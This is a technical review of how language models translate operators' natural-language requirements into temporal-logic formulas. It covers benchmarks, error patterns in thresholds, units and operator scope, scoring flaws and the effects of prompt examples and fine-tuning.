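Restricting the model's output to a grammar can also distort its choice among valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. If the model considers all five-digit binary strings equally likely, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time, and the grammar then forces every remaining digit to be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. *GrammarRL*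 (2026) warns that such constraints can substantially reduce semantic quality when the model's preferred outputs fit the grammar poorly. For an operator, this may be worse than a syntax error, because a formula that would have triggered an error message becomes a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

Maghera and colleagues allow a token only if some completion of the text would satisfy a semantic specification as well as the grammar. A translator built this way could exclude undefined names and, in principle, any threshold below 30 m, but it could still write 35 m when the operator intended a different value.

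Schön and colleagues have the model answer questions instead of writing free text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the four questions are whether the instruction contains a visit, whether it contains a place to avoid, and which place belongs to each. A fixed program inserts the answers into prepared formulas. For nested requirements, a second version starts with an empty formula and asks the model which symbol belongs in each open position. At the deepest permitted level, it offers only propositions, so the formula always ends.

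Such a translator can be right only if the intended formula is among those it can produce. Let $I$ be the instruction, $\Phi$ the intended formula and $T(I)$ the translator's output, and let $E$ be the event that the translator can express $\Phi$ or an equivalent formula. Schön and colleagues show that

$$P(T(I) \equiv \Phi) = P(E)\cdot P(T(I) \equiv \Phi \mid E)$$

A translator's accuracy is the chance that it can express the intended formula, multiplied by the chance that it chooses that formula when it can. A translator is called complete if it can express every formula intended for the system. In one test, the available options could express 674 of 678 reference formulas, or 99.4%. The translator's accuracy was about 80%, so nearly all its errors were wrong choices rather than missing options. The 99.4% may be optimistic for new missions, because the researchers designed the options after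 inspecting those formulas.

If a menu offers 30, 50 and 100 m, a translator can choose 30 m when the operator said 50 m. An operator who wants 80 m will get one of the three listed distances unless the menu includes "none of these".

### Why a check needs a record of intent

Suppose one operator wants at least 50 m on Monday and another wants at least 35 m on Tuesday, but the translator writes "at least 35 m" both times. If the map, vocabulary and site minimum stay the same, a check that receives only these and the formula must return the same result both days, even though the formula is wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday. Improving the solver cannot change this, because the check's inputs are identical.

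Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. A solver can test whether two formulas allow the same set of behaviours, but not whether a formula allows the set the user intended, because only the user knows what that set is.

The operator's sentence is some evidence of intent, and comparing it with the formula seems able to catch the Monday error, where the sentence contains 50 and the formula contains 35. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that even the sentence and the formula together don't allow a check, because a detail missing from the formula is probably missing from the sentence too, but that seems too pessimistic for this error. Software that compares the two does have to interpret the sentence, including phrases like "half an hour", and may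 make the same mistake as the translator. Taking the most common of several translations has the same weakness. In a programming task that Dai and colleagues examined, the most common formula among 30 samples was wrong, appearing eight times to the correct one's five.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes asking the user about concrete examples on which the candidate interpretations disagree. A drone operator could say whether a flight may pass 40 m from a building, and whether it may pass at 60 m. The answers "no" and "yes" would expose all three faulty constraints, because the 35 m and 5 m versions allow the 40 m flight and the reversed version forbids the 60 m flight. Any minimum distance above 40 m and up to 60 m would also fit those answers, so a translation with 45 m instead of 50 m would pass until someone asked about a flight between 45 m and 50 m from a building.

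## Benchmark tests of whether the logic is right

A benchmark supplies the record of intent that an automatic check lacks. It is a collection of sentences, each paired with a reference formula that states what the sentence should mean. Researchers give the sentences to a translator and count how many of its formulas agree with the references. For example, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, pair the instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" with this formula:

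```
F (p_red_box & F (storage & pd))
```

`p_red_box` is true when the robot has picked up the red box, `storage` when the robot is in the storage area, and `pd` when it puts down its load. In words, the formula is "eventually the robot picks up the red box, and eventually after that it is in storage and puts down its load."

### Matching the text or matching the meaning

The simplest way to score a translation is exact match, which compares its formula with the reference formula symbol by symbol. It never accepts a wrong formula, because identical formulas mean the same thing, but it rejects equivalent formulas that look different, such as `!F a` where the reference has `G !a`.

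The alternative is to test for equivalence with a tool such as Spot. Spot turns a formula into an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the behaviours satisfying the formula. If $\hat\varphi$ is the translator's formula and $\varphi$ the reference, the tool looks for a behaviour that satisfies $\hat\varphi$ but not $\varphi$, and for one that satisfies $\varphi$ but not $\hat\varphi$. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. The success rate over $N$ sentences is then

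$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat\varphi_i \equiv \varphi_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for an equivalent pair and 0 for any other.

A benchmark's results can depend heavily on how it scores formulas. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), 24.4% of the models' formulas were equivalent to the reference, but only 18.7% had the same structure. Comparing structures would have rejected at least a fifth of the correct formulas.

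An equivalence check is meaningful only if both formulas use the same proposition names. If the translator writes `at_home` and the reference has `home`, Spot treats them as unrelated. Researchers therefore give the translator a list of names or replace the names with placeholders such as `prop_1`. With placeholders, the test covers only the logic. *GinSign* (2025) points out that a translator can then score well without linking the propositions to the right things.

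### Where current models stand

Schön and colleagues published the most recent scores in November 2026. They tested two cloud models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on three sets of sentences and used Spot to check equivalence.

| Test set | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Unseen formula shapes | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
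| Mine-rover commands | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Both models received a prompt with rules, examples and the available propositions. Each model ran only once on each test set, and GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, so the small differences between the two models are weak evidence that one is better. Results differ much more between test sets than between models.

The rover commands are the most regular. Each combines up to three requirements from eleven families, such as visiting a place, patrolling or avoiding an area, and the rover's list of propositions never changes. In one command, the rover must collect an explosive charge, blast a particular vein, leave the danger area within a minute and drive back to the exit. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of the 599 commands wrong. If errors were independent, an operator issuing ten such commands would still have about a one-in-four chance of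 getting at least one faulty constraint.

The robot instructions come from Sundarsingh and colleagues and name many more places and objects. Some of the errors here may come from the data rather than the models. In 1.8% of the pairs, typos and inconsistent names left the list of propositions without one that the reference needed.

The set with unseen shapes comes from Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Software first generated random formulas and discarded those that were contradictory, trivial or duplicates. Fixed rules then turned each remaining formula into stilted English, which three language models paraphrased. For the robot version, the group replaced the placeholders with coloured regions and had a model rewrite the sentences as instructions.

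This procedure yields far more varied logic than filling in templates. The three test sets in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) were built from 43 templates, so most of their sentences repeat the same logic with different names. Even the 1,992 sentences used by Schön and colleagues contain only 249 different formulas, each in eight wordings.

These formula shapes are "unseen" in the sense that Schön and colleagues kept them out of the training data for their own fine-tuned translators. They did not train the cloud models, so for those models the drop to 74% reflects how hard the sentences are, not whether the shapes were in the training data.

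Bayat and colleagues studied what makes a sentence hard to translate by testing five models on their placeholder sentences and relating success to several measures at once. The strongest predictor was the size of the smallest automaton they could build for the reference, which roughly reflects how many different situations the rule must distinguish. An increase of one standard deviation in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The same increase in sentence length cut them by about 9%, and that effect was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

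An operator's requirement can be short and still be mistranslated. "Visit the depot, then the bridge, then the tower, and never cross the railway" has an ordinary structure. "Whenever you are over the road, stay away from the depot until you have passed the tower" is about as long, but it nests an "until" inside a "whenever". On rules with unusual nesting, the best current models get roughly one formula in four wrong. A translator's good record on routine missions is therefore weak evidence that it will handle an unusual rule correctly.

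The one-in-four figure is not a forecast, because random formulas include many that no operator would want, and some of the sentences may misdescribe their formulas. After inspecting the paraphrases that every model had got wrong, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, and the average score rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The coloured-region instructions then went through another round of machine rewriting, which could have introduced new mistakes.

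Models are also improving quickly. Bayat and colleagues measured a score of 48.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on their robot instructions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0% in the later test. The two tests used different prompts and different selections of sentences, so not all of the gain comes from the newer model.

### Missing "eventually" and missing "until"

Requirements from industry are harder than most benchmark sentences. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for turning the solar panels or the craft towards the sun and one for managing propulsion. The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 for sentences in academic test sets, and 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% in the academic sets. Two experts translated each requirement independently,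 and a senior engineer reviewed the agreed formulas.

GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, got 49 of the 112 right when the prompt contained only a short instruction. It found 98.5% of the propositions in the references, so its errors were mostly in how it combined them. Its formulas averaged 0.76 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures overlapping sequences of symbols. The average was this high because a formula with one wrong operator still shares most of its symbols with the reference.

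One requirement says that in a certain navigation mode the output "will be set to" one of four types of computation. With two of the four, and shortened names, the formulas were:

```
GPT-4o:     G (valid_mode -> (low_altitude | high_altitude))
Reference:  G (valid_mode -> (F low_altitude | F high_altitude))
```

GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula requires the output to be set from the first moment of the mode. The reference formula allows the system time to determine which computation it needs. The words "will be set" fit both formulas, and GPT-4o was given only the sentence, without the experts' knowledge of how the system behaves.

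Another requirement concerns a craft that computes its angles with two navigation modules. It must use a weighted average of their readings "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". Again with shortened names:

```
GPT-4o:     G ((dual & !single & !gps) -> average)
Reference:  G (dual -> (average U (single | gps)))
```

The reference formula requires averaging to continue until one of the two events occurs. GPT-4o's formula has no "until" and requires averaging only at moments when `dual` is true. If `dual` became false for a second without either event occurring, the system could stop averaging and still satisfy GPT-4o's formula.

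But the reference is questionable too. It uses the ordinary `U` instead of weak until, so a craft that flew on two modules permanently, with no GPS, would violate it, even though the English word "unless" allows this.

Ma and colleagues sorted the wrong formulas into five categories. With the short prompt, most errors were misread timing or lost nesting, in which the model flattens a condition inside another condition into a single list. Another category, ambiguity, covers sentences that don't determine a single formula. In one requirement, the control system should start adjusting the heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The translator used "eventually", while the experts wanted "in the next state".

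The study also shows that a high score on an easy benchmark can be misleading. When Ma and colleagues ran NL2TL, an older prompting method, with GPT-4o, its output matched the reference text exactly for about 96% of the academic sentences. On the spacecraft requirements it scored 65.2%, even though experts judged the meaning and could accept a differently written formula. The group's own method, in which the model first builds a tree of conditions and fixed rules then produce the final formula, scored 88.4%. Its remaining errors all involved ambiguity or missing context.

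The spacecraft requirements are confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the test with current models. Ma and colleagues also excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", because LTL can't express them directly.

### Operators in the wrong place

Danso and colleagues used sentences that were shorter but chosen to be tricky. They took 306 from Little Tricky Logic, a study of how people misunderstand LTL, and 141 from textbooks. Each sentence came with a list linking its phrases to propositions. The researchers tested seven models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and used the model checker NuSMV to check whether formulas were equivalent.

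They compared three prompt formats. A minimal version listed the symbols, and a detailed one added a grammar and definitions. The third presented each operator as a Python class and had the model build the formula from these classes, so `G (p -> F q)` became roughly `Always(LImplies(p, Eventually(q)))`. In this format every operator has its own brackets, so the model has to state what each one applies to.

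The average of 24.4% covers all models and prompts, including many outputs that were not valid LTL. The best combinations scored 65.6% with the minimal prompt, 64.8% with the detailed one and 72.1% with Python. Flaws in the detailed prompt may have lowered its scores. It prohibited operators about the past but also listed them among the permitted symbols, and its definitions left out "until".

The most common error was applying an operator to the wrong part of the formula. Models also swapped "always" and "eventually", or changed the time span in phrases such as "after the last state in which" something holds. They had trouble reading formulas too. With the minimal prompt, they recognised only 56% of the behaviours that satisfied a given formula and 59% of those that violated it. Using Python raised these figures to 78% and 81%.

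NuSMV also tested entailment in each direction, which shows whether a wrong formula is too loose or too strict, a difference that matters a great deal for safety. By the definitions given with the results, about 10% of the formulas were too loose and 7% too strict. However, the paper concludes that models tend to make formulas too strict, and its summary table labels the directions the opposite way from those definitions. The paper therefore doesn't settle which error is more common.

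In a smaller test, Danso and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 56 security requirements, such as when a user must log in again. They reported a success rate of 53.1% without examples in the prompt. That rate excludes formulas that are malformed or use the wrong propositions, and it corresponds to 17 correct formulas out of 32. Counted against all 56 requirements, 17 would be 30%. Schön and colleagues count an output that doesn't parse as wrong, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

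Those 56 requirements came from VERIFY, a collection of 218,871 pairs from thirteen fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. Quansah and Bonnah trained their translator on VERIFY, holding back 10% for testing. In that test, 27.8% of the translator's formulas were equivalent to the reference, even though 86.2% were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 7% and 15%, depending on the model and whether the prompt contained examples.

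These low scores come from older or smaller models, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 would do on the same requirements. The pattern of errors is more informative because it recurs across studies. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed the automatic checks. In 41 the grouping was wrong, and in 28 the translator had confused "until" with a related operator such as weak until. Only 17 had a wrong, missing or invented proposition. Schön and colleagues don't break down the cloud models' errors, so it is unclear whether the newest models make the same kinds of errors, only less often.

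### What the reference leaves out

A high score shows that a translator agrees with the people or software that wrote the references, but an operator might disagree with them. One of the six examples in Bayat and colleagues' prompt pairs the sentence "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with `prop_1 -> G prop_2`. Without a `G` at the front, an LTL formula applies only to the first moment. Suppose a drone operator says, "If the battery is low, then from that point on stay near home." A formula of this shape would restrict the drone only if its battery were already low at take-off. The operator almost certainly wants `G (battery_low -> G near_home)`, which would count as an error on the benchmark.

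The red-box formula also has a gap. It requires the robot to put something down in storage, but that object doesn't have to be the red box. A robot could satisfy the formula by picking up the box, leaving it in a corridor and putting a different object down in storage. A translator that wrote a stricter formula to close this gap would be marked wrong.

Sentences written by real operators would improve these benchmarks, but Schön and colleagues describe human-written instructions as scarce and limited to particular systems. A language model paraphrased even their own 599 rover commands.

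An equivalence score also does not measure how serious an error is. Suppose the instruction is to visit street 5 and then house 4, and the reference is `F (street_5 & F house_4)`. A translator that writes `F (street_5 & X F house_4)` fails the test, because the added `X` requires the robot to be at house 4 at least one step after it is at street 5. If the two places do not overlap, the robot cannot be at both at once, so the two formulas allow the same real journeys. Now suppose the instruction is never to enter parking lot 2, and the translator writes `F !parking_lot_2` instead of `G !parking_lot_2`. The robot may then drive through the lot any number of times, as long as it is outside at least once. Each formula counts as one error, so the 17 errors behind a score of 97.2% on the rover commands could all be harmless differences or all be missing prohibitions.

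## Tests on distances, units, time limits and names

LTL benchmarks cannot test whether a translator gets thresholds right, because engineers define thresholds outside the formula. An STL translator has to write each threshold into the formula, along with the variable, the comparison sign and the time window.

### A benchmark that requires calculation

Ye and colleagues published STL-Bench in May 2026 to test this. It contains 28,880 requirements with reference formulas, in English and Chinese, from six engineering domains: driving, robotics, industrial control, environmental monitoring, electrical systems and aerospace. About 73% of the requirements need at least one calculation to write the formula. The annotations list 7,337 duration conversions, 5,161 unit conversions and 4,527 arithmetic calculations.

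The group started with formulas, using templates to fix the variables, thresholds and time windows. A language model then wrote an engineering-style sentence to match each formula. People wrote roughly 200 more requirements without the templates.

A requirement that an aircraft be above 10,000 ft at 200 knots or more within half an hour needs three conversions, for altitude, speed and time. A knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 m, per hour. The errors in the last column are illustrative examples, not recorded ones.

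| Phrase | Calculation | Number in the formula | A plausible slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within half an hour" | 0.5 × 3,600 | 1,800 s | 30, which leaves the aircraft half a minute |
| "10,000 ft" | 10,000 × 0.3048 | 3,048 m | 10,000, which is more than three times too high |
| "200 knots" | 200 × 1,852 ÷ 3,600 | 102.89 m/s | 89.41, from reading knots as miles per hour, which allows a speed 13% too low |

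Only the third slip loosens the rule, so it is the one most likely to go unnoticed.

### What GPT-5.4 got wrong

Ye and colleagues sorted 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4 by type of error, after setting aside cases where the reference formula was at fault.

| Error | Formulas | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented temporal operator | 30 | 40.0% |
| Wrong number or unit conversion | 26 | 34.7% |
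| Ambiguous signal name | 26 | 34.7% |

The counts add up to 82 because some formulas had more than one error. With so few formulas, the true share of number errors could be from about 25% to 46%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the kinds of error are more useful than the rates.

The table probably leaves out other common faults. One of the benchmark's two scores compares only the arrangement of operators, ignoring names and numbers. If the 45 of the 75 formulas with no invented operator had been wrong only in their names and numbers, that score would have been far higher than the full score. For GPT-5.4 in English, it was 24% and the full score was 22%.

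The invented operators often came from verbs of motion. One requirement says that if a current "surges past 75 amperes", the voltage must have been stable beforehand. The reference formula tests `current > 75`, while GPT-5.4 wrote `Rise(current > 75)`, which is true only at the moment of crossing. Suppose the current crosses 75 at second 10 and stays at 80 amperes for a minute, and the voltage starts to fluctuate at second 20. The reference formula detects the fluctuation because it tests the voltage for as long as the current is above 75, but GPT-5.4's formula misses it because it tests the voltage only at second 10.

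Whether this is an error depends partly on convention. Ye and colleagues use *rise* only where a requirement explicitly describes a transition, but many readers would take "surges past" to describe one. An operator who wanted a single check per surge would prefer GPT-5.4's formula. Some of the 40% may therefore be disagreements about what the English wording means.

The next example is clearer. It comes from ReasonSTL, the small model that Ye and colleagues trained themselves. For the 120 seconds of a manoeuvre, an antenna's pitch $p$ has to remain below 1.2 degrees, and whenever it goes above 0.8 it has 15 seconds to return below 0.5. The reference formula is

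$$G_{[0,120]}\big((p<1.2)\wedge(p>0.8\rightarrow F_{[0,15]}(p<0.5))\big)$$

and ReasonSTL wrote

$$G_{[0,120]}(p<1.2)\;\wedge\;(p>0.8\rightarrow F_{[0,15]}(p<0.5))$$

All five numbers are right, but the bracket after "always" closes too early, so the recovery rule applies only at second 0. An antenna that starts at 0 degrees could drift to 1 degree at second 20, stay there for the remaining 100 seconds, and still satisfy the formula. Software that compared the numbers in the sentence with those in the formula would miss this error.

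### Altered, omitted and invented conditions

An earlier error count suggests that training reduces operator errors more easily than errors in numerical values. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared three trained translators on a sample of 100 formulas. The simplest, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, made 39 operator errors and 27 numerical errors. The best made 15 and 18. Better training therefore cut operator errors by more than half but numerical errors by only a third, and numerical errors were the best translator's most common fault. These models are small and old by current standards.

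One of the paper's examples requires a temperature above 22 °C for the first two hours and then above 30 °C at some time between the second and fourth hours. The reference formula uses the windows [0,2] and [2,4]. The fine-tuned Llama model used 120 and 240 instead, which would be correct if time were measured in minutes. An STL formula doesn't state its unit of time, so a monitor that measures time in hours would apply the first rule for five days. The model also added a condition, not in the requirement, that the temperature stay above 30 °C throughout the second two hours.

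In another example, a car must apply its rear brake within two seconds if the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear. The model omitted the reverse-gear condition, so its formula would also require a car on a motorway to brake when another car was close behind.

Language models make similar errors when they write optimisation problems. *OptArgus* (2026) lists reversed inequalities, constraints that are too weak or too strong, and tolerances on the wrong scale. In *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026), training a model with 7 billion parameters reduced basic structural errors, but missing constraints made up 8.5% of the remaining errors and incorrect constraints 15.5%.

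A translator may also replace an unusual number with a more plausible one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed single numbers, symbols or steps in mathematical proofs and had seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate the altered proofs into a language for machine-checked proofs. If an altered proof stated that 2x + 3 = 17 gives 2x = 16, a faithful translation would keep the mistaken 16. The models often restored the original content instead, which in this example would be 14.

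This is only indirect evidence about mission rules. Arithmetic shows that 16 is wrong, but nothing in "stay 80 m from buildings" suggests that 80 should be 50. A familiar legal limit or a number in the prompt's example might also lead a model to replace the stated number, but the proof experiment didn't test that.

Results were better in a study of medical requirements. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They then altered the requirements and used a solver to compare each altered version with the original formulas. The solver detected 62 of 64 changed values and 60 of 64 violated limits. This method needs a trusted original formula, which an operator with a new requirement doesn't have.

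Hall and Eiers also translated each requirement five times and found that for 12 of the 64, the translations differed in meaning. One of these requirements gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C. Some translations included both end points, some excluded both, and some excluded 33 but included 40. The difference hardly matters for a drone's distance from a wall, which is almost never exactly 50 m, but it does matter for whole numbers. If a drone may not fly over "more than two people", a translation that uses `people >= 2` in the ban also forbids flight over exactly two people.

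### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software

ReasonSTL leaves arithmetic to four small programs that it can call, which convert durations, convert units, evaluate expressions and calculate the time between two dates. To convert 10,000 ft to metres, the model writes a request containing the number and the two units, and the program returns 3048.0. The model then reads that result and continues writing.

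*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) shows why this can help. Atta-Duncan gave five open-weight systems word problems with the same quantities in different units. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the problems when the quantities were in the units of the answer, but only 69.9% when they were in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres. The other four systems solved between 97.1% and 99.9% of the converted problems.

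Of Mistral's 301 errors on the converted problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 cm each, and the model had to give the total length in metres. It correctly calculated 3,630 cm but then answered "3630 meters". The answer has the right format, so a grammar check would accept it.

A conversion program would have returned 36.3 if the model had called it. The model still has to choose which number to convert, which unit the operator meant, which variable to assign the result to and whether to use $\ge$ or $\le$. If an operator types "stay 150 from buildings", the program cannot determine whether the distance is in metres or feet. Human reviewers accepted only 53% of the English formulas ReasonSTL produced, even with its four programs.

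Comparing two quantities is also safer in ordinary software. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked small open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were close. Two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained the models' preferences better than exact conversion did. For a drone, a model might have to judge whether "at least 150 ft" satisfies a site minimum of 50 m. It doesn't, because 150 ft is 45.72 m, but comparing the numbers alone would suggest that it does.

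*An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) describes a building-monitoring assistant whose developers moved such comparisons out of the language model after it failed at them. In one case, the model reported an air-pollutant reading of 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8. The actual reading was 1.25 and the limit 0.102, so the model had invented both numbers and reported a reading about twelve times the limit as acceptable. The replacement code compares a reading with a limit only if both have the same unit, and otherwise reports the reading as unrated. These incidents occurred during development and give no error rate, but the rule would also suit mission-planning software, which could stop and ask when a unit is missing or a conversion needs an assumption.

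### Errors in the answer key and the scoring

Some of STL-Bench's reference formulas contain unit errors themselves. In one requirement, a robot's gripper must stay within a 5 cm radius of a target at x = 1,800 mm and y = 200 mm. In metres, the condition should be

$$\sqrt{(x-1.8)^2+(y-0.2)^2}\le 0.05$$

The reference formula instead requires x to be between 1.795 and 1.805 and y between 0.195 and 0.205. This defines a square that extends 5 mm from the target in each direction, so the shape is wrong and the distance is off by a factor of ten. A translator that wrote the correct formula would be marked wrong. Ye and colleagues found this error by inspection, but they audited only part of the benchmark by hand, so others may remain.

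The scoring program causes another problem because it accepts a difference of up to 0.1 in any threshold or time limit, whatever the unit. This is strict for an altitude of 3,048 m, since it rejects 3,050 m, a value few operators would object to. But it is far too lenient for a radius of 0.05 m, because both 0.005 and 0.15 would pass. It can also hide the error in the answer key. A translator that wrote a square reaching 5 cm from the target, with x between 1.75 and 1.85, would match the faulty 5 mm key, because each limit differs by only 0.045. STL-Bench therefore can't reliably show whether a translator gets centimetre-scale distances right when the formula uses metres. A 50 m rule is less affected, since only values between 49.9 and 50.1 would pass.

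The program also counts a formula as wrong if it uses a different name from the key, such as `rotational_speed` instead of `rpm`. This is one reason human reviewers accepted 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's English formulas in a sample of 100, while the automatic score was 26%. But a planner whose software defines only `rpm` cannot use a formula about `rotational_speed`, however clear the name is to a person.

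### Matching words to a fixed list of names

*GinSign* describes a translator that can use only names defined in the system. The system's vocabulary consists of predicates (actions or relations, such as `deliver`), constants (particular things, such as `backpack` and `loading_dock`) and types, which determine which constants each predicate accepts. To translate "find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", a language model has to match "bookbag" to `backpack` and "shipping" to `loading_dock`.

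The translator first writes the formula with placeholders, as in `F (prop_1 & F prop_2)`, and then fills each placeholder in two steps. First, a small classifier reads the phrase that the placeholder stands for, together with the list of predicates, and picks a predicate. Software then removes all constants except those of the types this predicate requires, and the classifier picks from the rest. If the list has more than 20 entries, the classifier picks one from each group of 20 and then chooses among those.

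Choosing the predicate first, then the items and locations it applies to, breaks one large choice into several small ones. The test warehouse has five predicates, 80 items and two locations, which can form 322 statements, 160 of them about delivery. For a delivery, the classifier chooses among the five predicates, then the 80 items, then the two locations. It cannot invent a name or put a location where an item belongs.

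The next table compares this translator with Lang2LTL, an older system that matches phrases to names by similarity. It gives the share of formulas with the right logic and the share with both the right logic and the right names.

| Test | Lang2LTL, logic | Lang2LTL, logic and names | *GinSign*, logic | *GinSign*, logic and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
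| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

Lang2LTL got the logic of every warehouse instruction right but still produced a wrong formula for 61% of them. The warehouse is the hardest of the three because people use many words for the same item.

The comparison with general-purpose models is less one-sided. Researchers scored each model's choice of constants with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model picks wrong names or misses right ones. In the warehouse, the trained classifier scored 94.2 and GPT-4o scored 70.3. In search and rescue, GPT-4o scored 95.1 and the classifier scored 91.1. The warehouse result is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o is an old model and had only a prompt, whereas the classifier had trained on these vocabularies.

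The classifier does worse on new names. When the researchers withheld some of the warehouse constants from training, its F1 score on those constants was 66.7, but its accuracy was 94.2%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in a minority of names. The classifier would be less reliable when an operator adds a new landing site to the map.

The classifier also has to choose something from its list. If an operator says "stay away from the playground" and the map has no playground, the classifier might choose `park`, and the formula would pass any check for undefined names. The method does not cover numbers or time limits either. In "stay 50 m from the depot", it could link "the depot" to the right place on the map, but the language model would still have to get the 50 right.

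## Comparisons of prompt examples and fine-tuning

A general-purpose model has to learn which formal language to write, which names a system uses, and how its engineers interpret ambiguous English. A developer can teach it these things by putting worked examples in the prompt, which takes minutes, or by fine-tuning it on thousands of requirements paired with their formal translations. Several groups have used the same test while changing only the examples or training the model received, which shows what each method contributes.

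### What an example supplies

Suppose a prompt pairs the sentence "Keep 30 m from the mast for the first ten minutes" with `G[0,600](dist_mast >= 30)`. The model can infer conventions from this pair that the operator's next sentence will not state: the system counts time in seconds and distance in metres, names a distance by adding the object's name to `dist_`, and accepts a distance of exactly 30 m.

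Prompt examples matter most when the model has had little exposure to the target language. In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) had GPT-5.5 use their group's programming library to write programs for five drone missions, such as surveying a farm or inspecting a power cable. Without examples, every mission failed. Two examples of flights between waypoints were enough for the delivery and farm-survey missions, which resemble such flights, but not for the other three. Only the full set of examples worked for all five.

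One example may be enough if the model only needs to see the format. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested the translation of help-desk requests into access rules. A single example improved accuracy significantly, and more examples didn't improve it further, which suggests that the model learned the input and output format rather than anything about the subject.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GSCE*, found a different pattern in a task where the format was not the main difficulty. They gave 44 flight instructions, such as "Fly 5 meters down, then fly 4 meters up", to two models that are now old, and ran the resulting code in a simulator three times per instruction. Every prompt described the available functions. To this base they added written rules about directions and coordinates, three worked examples, or both.

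| Added to the basic prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Written rules | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| Written rules and examples that don't apply them | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| Examples that apply the rules | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| Written rules and examples that apply them | 90.9% | 89.4% |

Adding examples that did not apply the rules raised the score by about two percentage points over the written rules alone, which is within the noise for 132 runs. Examples that did apply them added 39 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 30 for GPT-4o. A developer who wants a translator to handle "until" in a particular way should therefore include an "until" example, since another distance rule is unlikely to help.

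The GSCE and AeroGen models wrote flight programs, not constraints, so the size of these effects may not carry over to temporal logic. Large models' training data includes a great deal of LTL from textbooks and papers, but probably very little of one research group's library.

### Why AeroGen's 8% to 100% is not the effect of examples

AeroGen's main result is that mission success rose from 8% to 100% when Astu and Simmhan added information about the drone (battery, speed and sensors), the available computers and image-analysis models, and the surroundings (obstacles, flight corridors and altitude limits). Examples did not cause the rise, because the prompt that scored 8% already contained them, along with descriptions of the functions, coding guidelines and flight limits.

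Each of the five missions ran five times with each version of the prompt. The success rate was 24% without the information about computers and analysis models, 60% without the surroundings, 80% without the drone's details and 100% with everything. The delivery mission failed when the prompt left out the surroundings, because the program could not steer around obstacles it had no record of.

The missions also failed without examples, so neither component was sufficient by itself, and the 100% can't meaningfully be divided between them. Likewise, an example can show a constraint translator how to write `distance(X, building)`, but the prompt must also specify whether the map has a feature called `building`.

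### How many examples, and which ones

Studies disagree on the best number of examples. Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond three or four. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that accuracy on database queries rose with up to three examples and then declined. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025), which tested translation into a formal language for reaction networks, found gains up to 20 or 30 examples, and GPT-4o eventually reached 99%. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) found that more examples did not reliably help on hard problems that combine logic and arithmetic, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

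The differences make some sense, because a language with many constructions needs many examples to show them all, and examples can't help much when a model fails at the reasoning itself. Temporal logic involves both problems. In LTL translation tests by Bayat and colleagues, success fell similarly with and without examples as the formulas became more complex, so examples don't remove the difficulty of nested rules.

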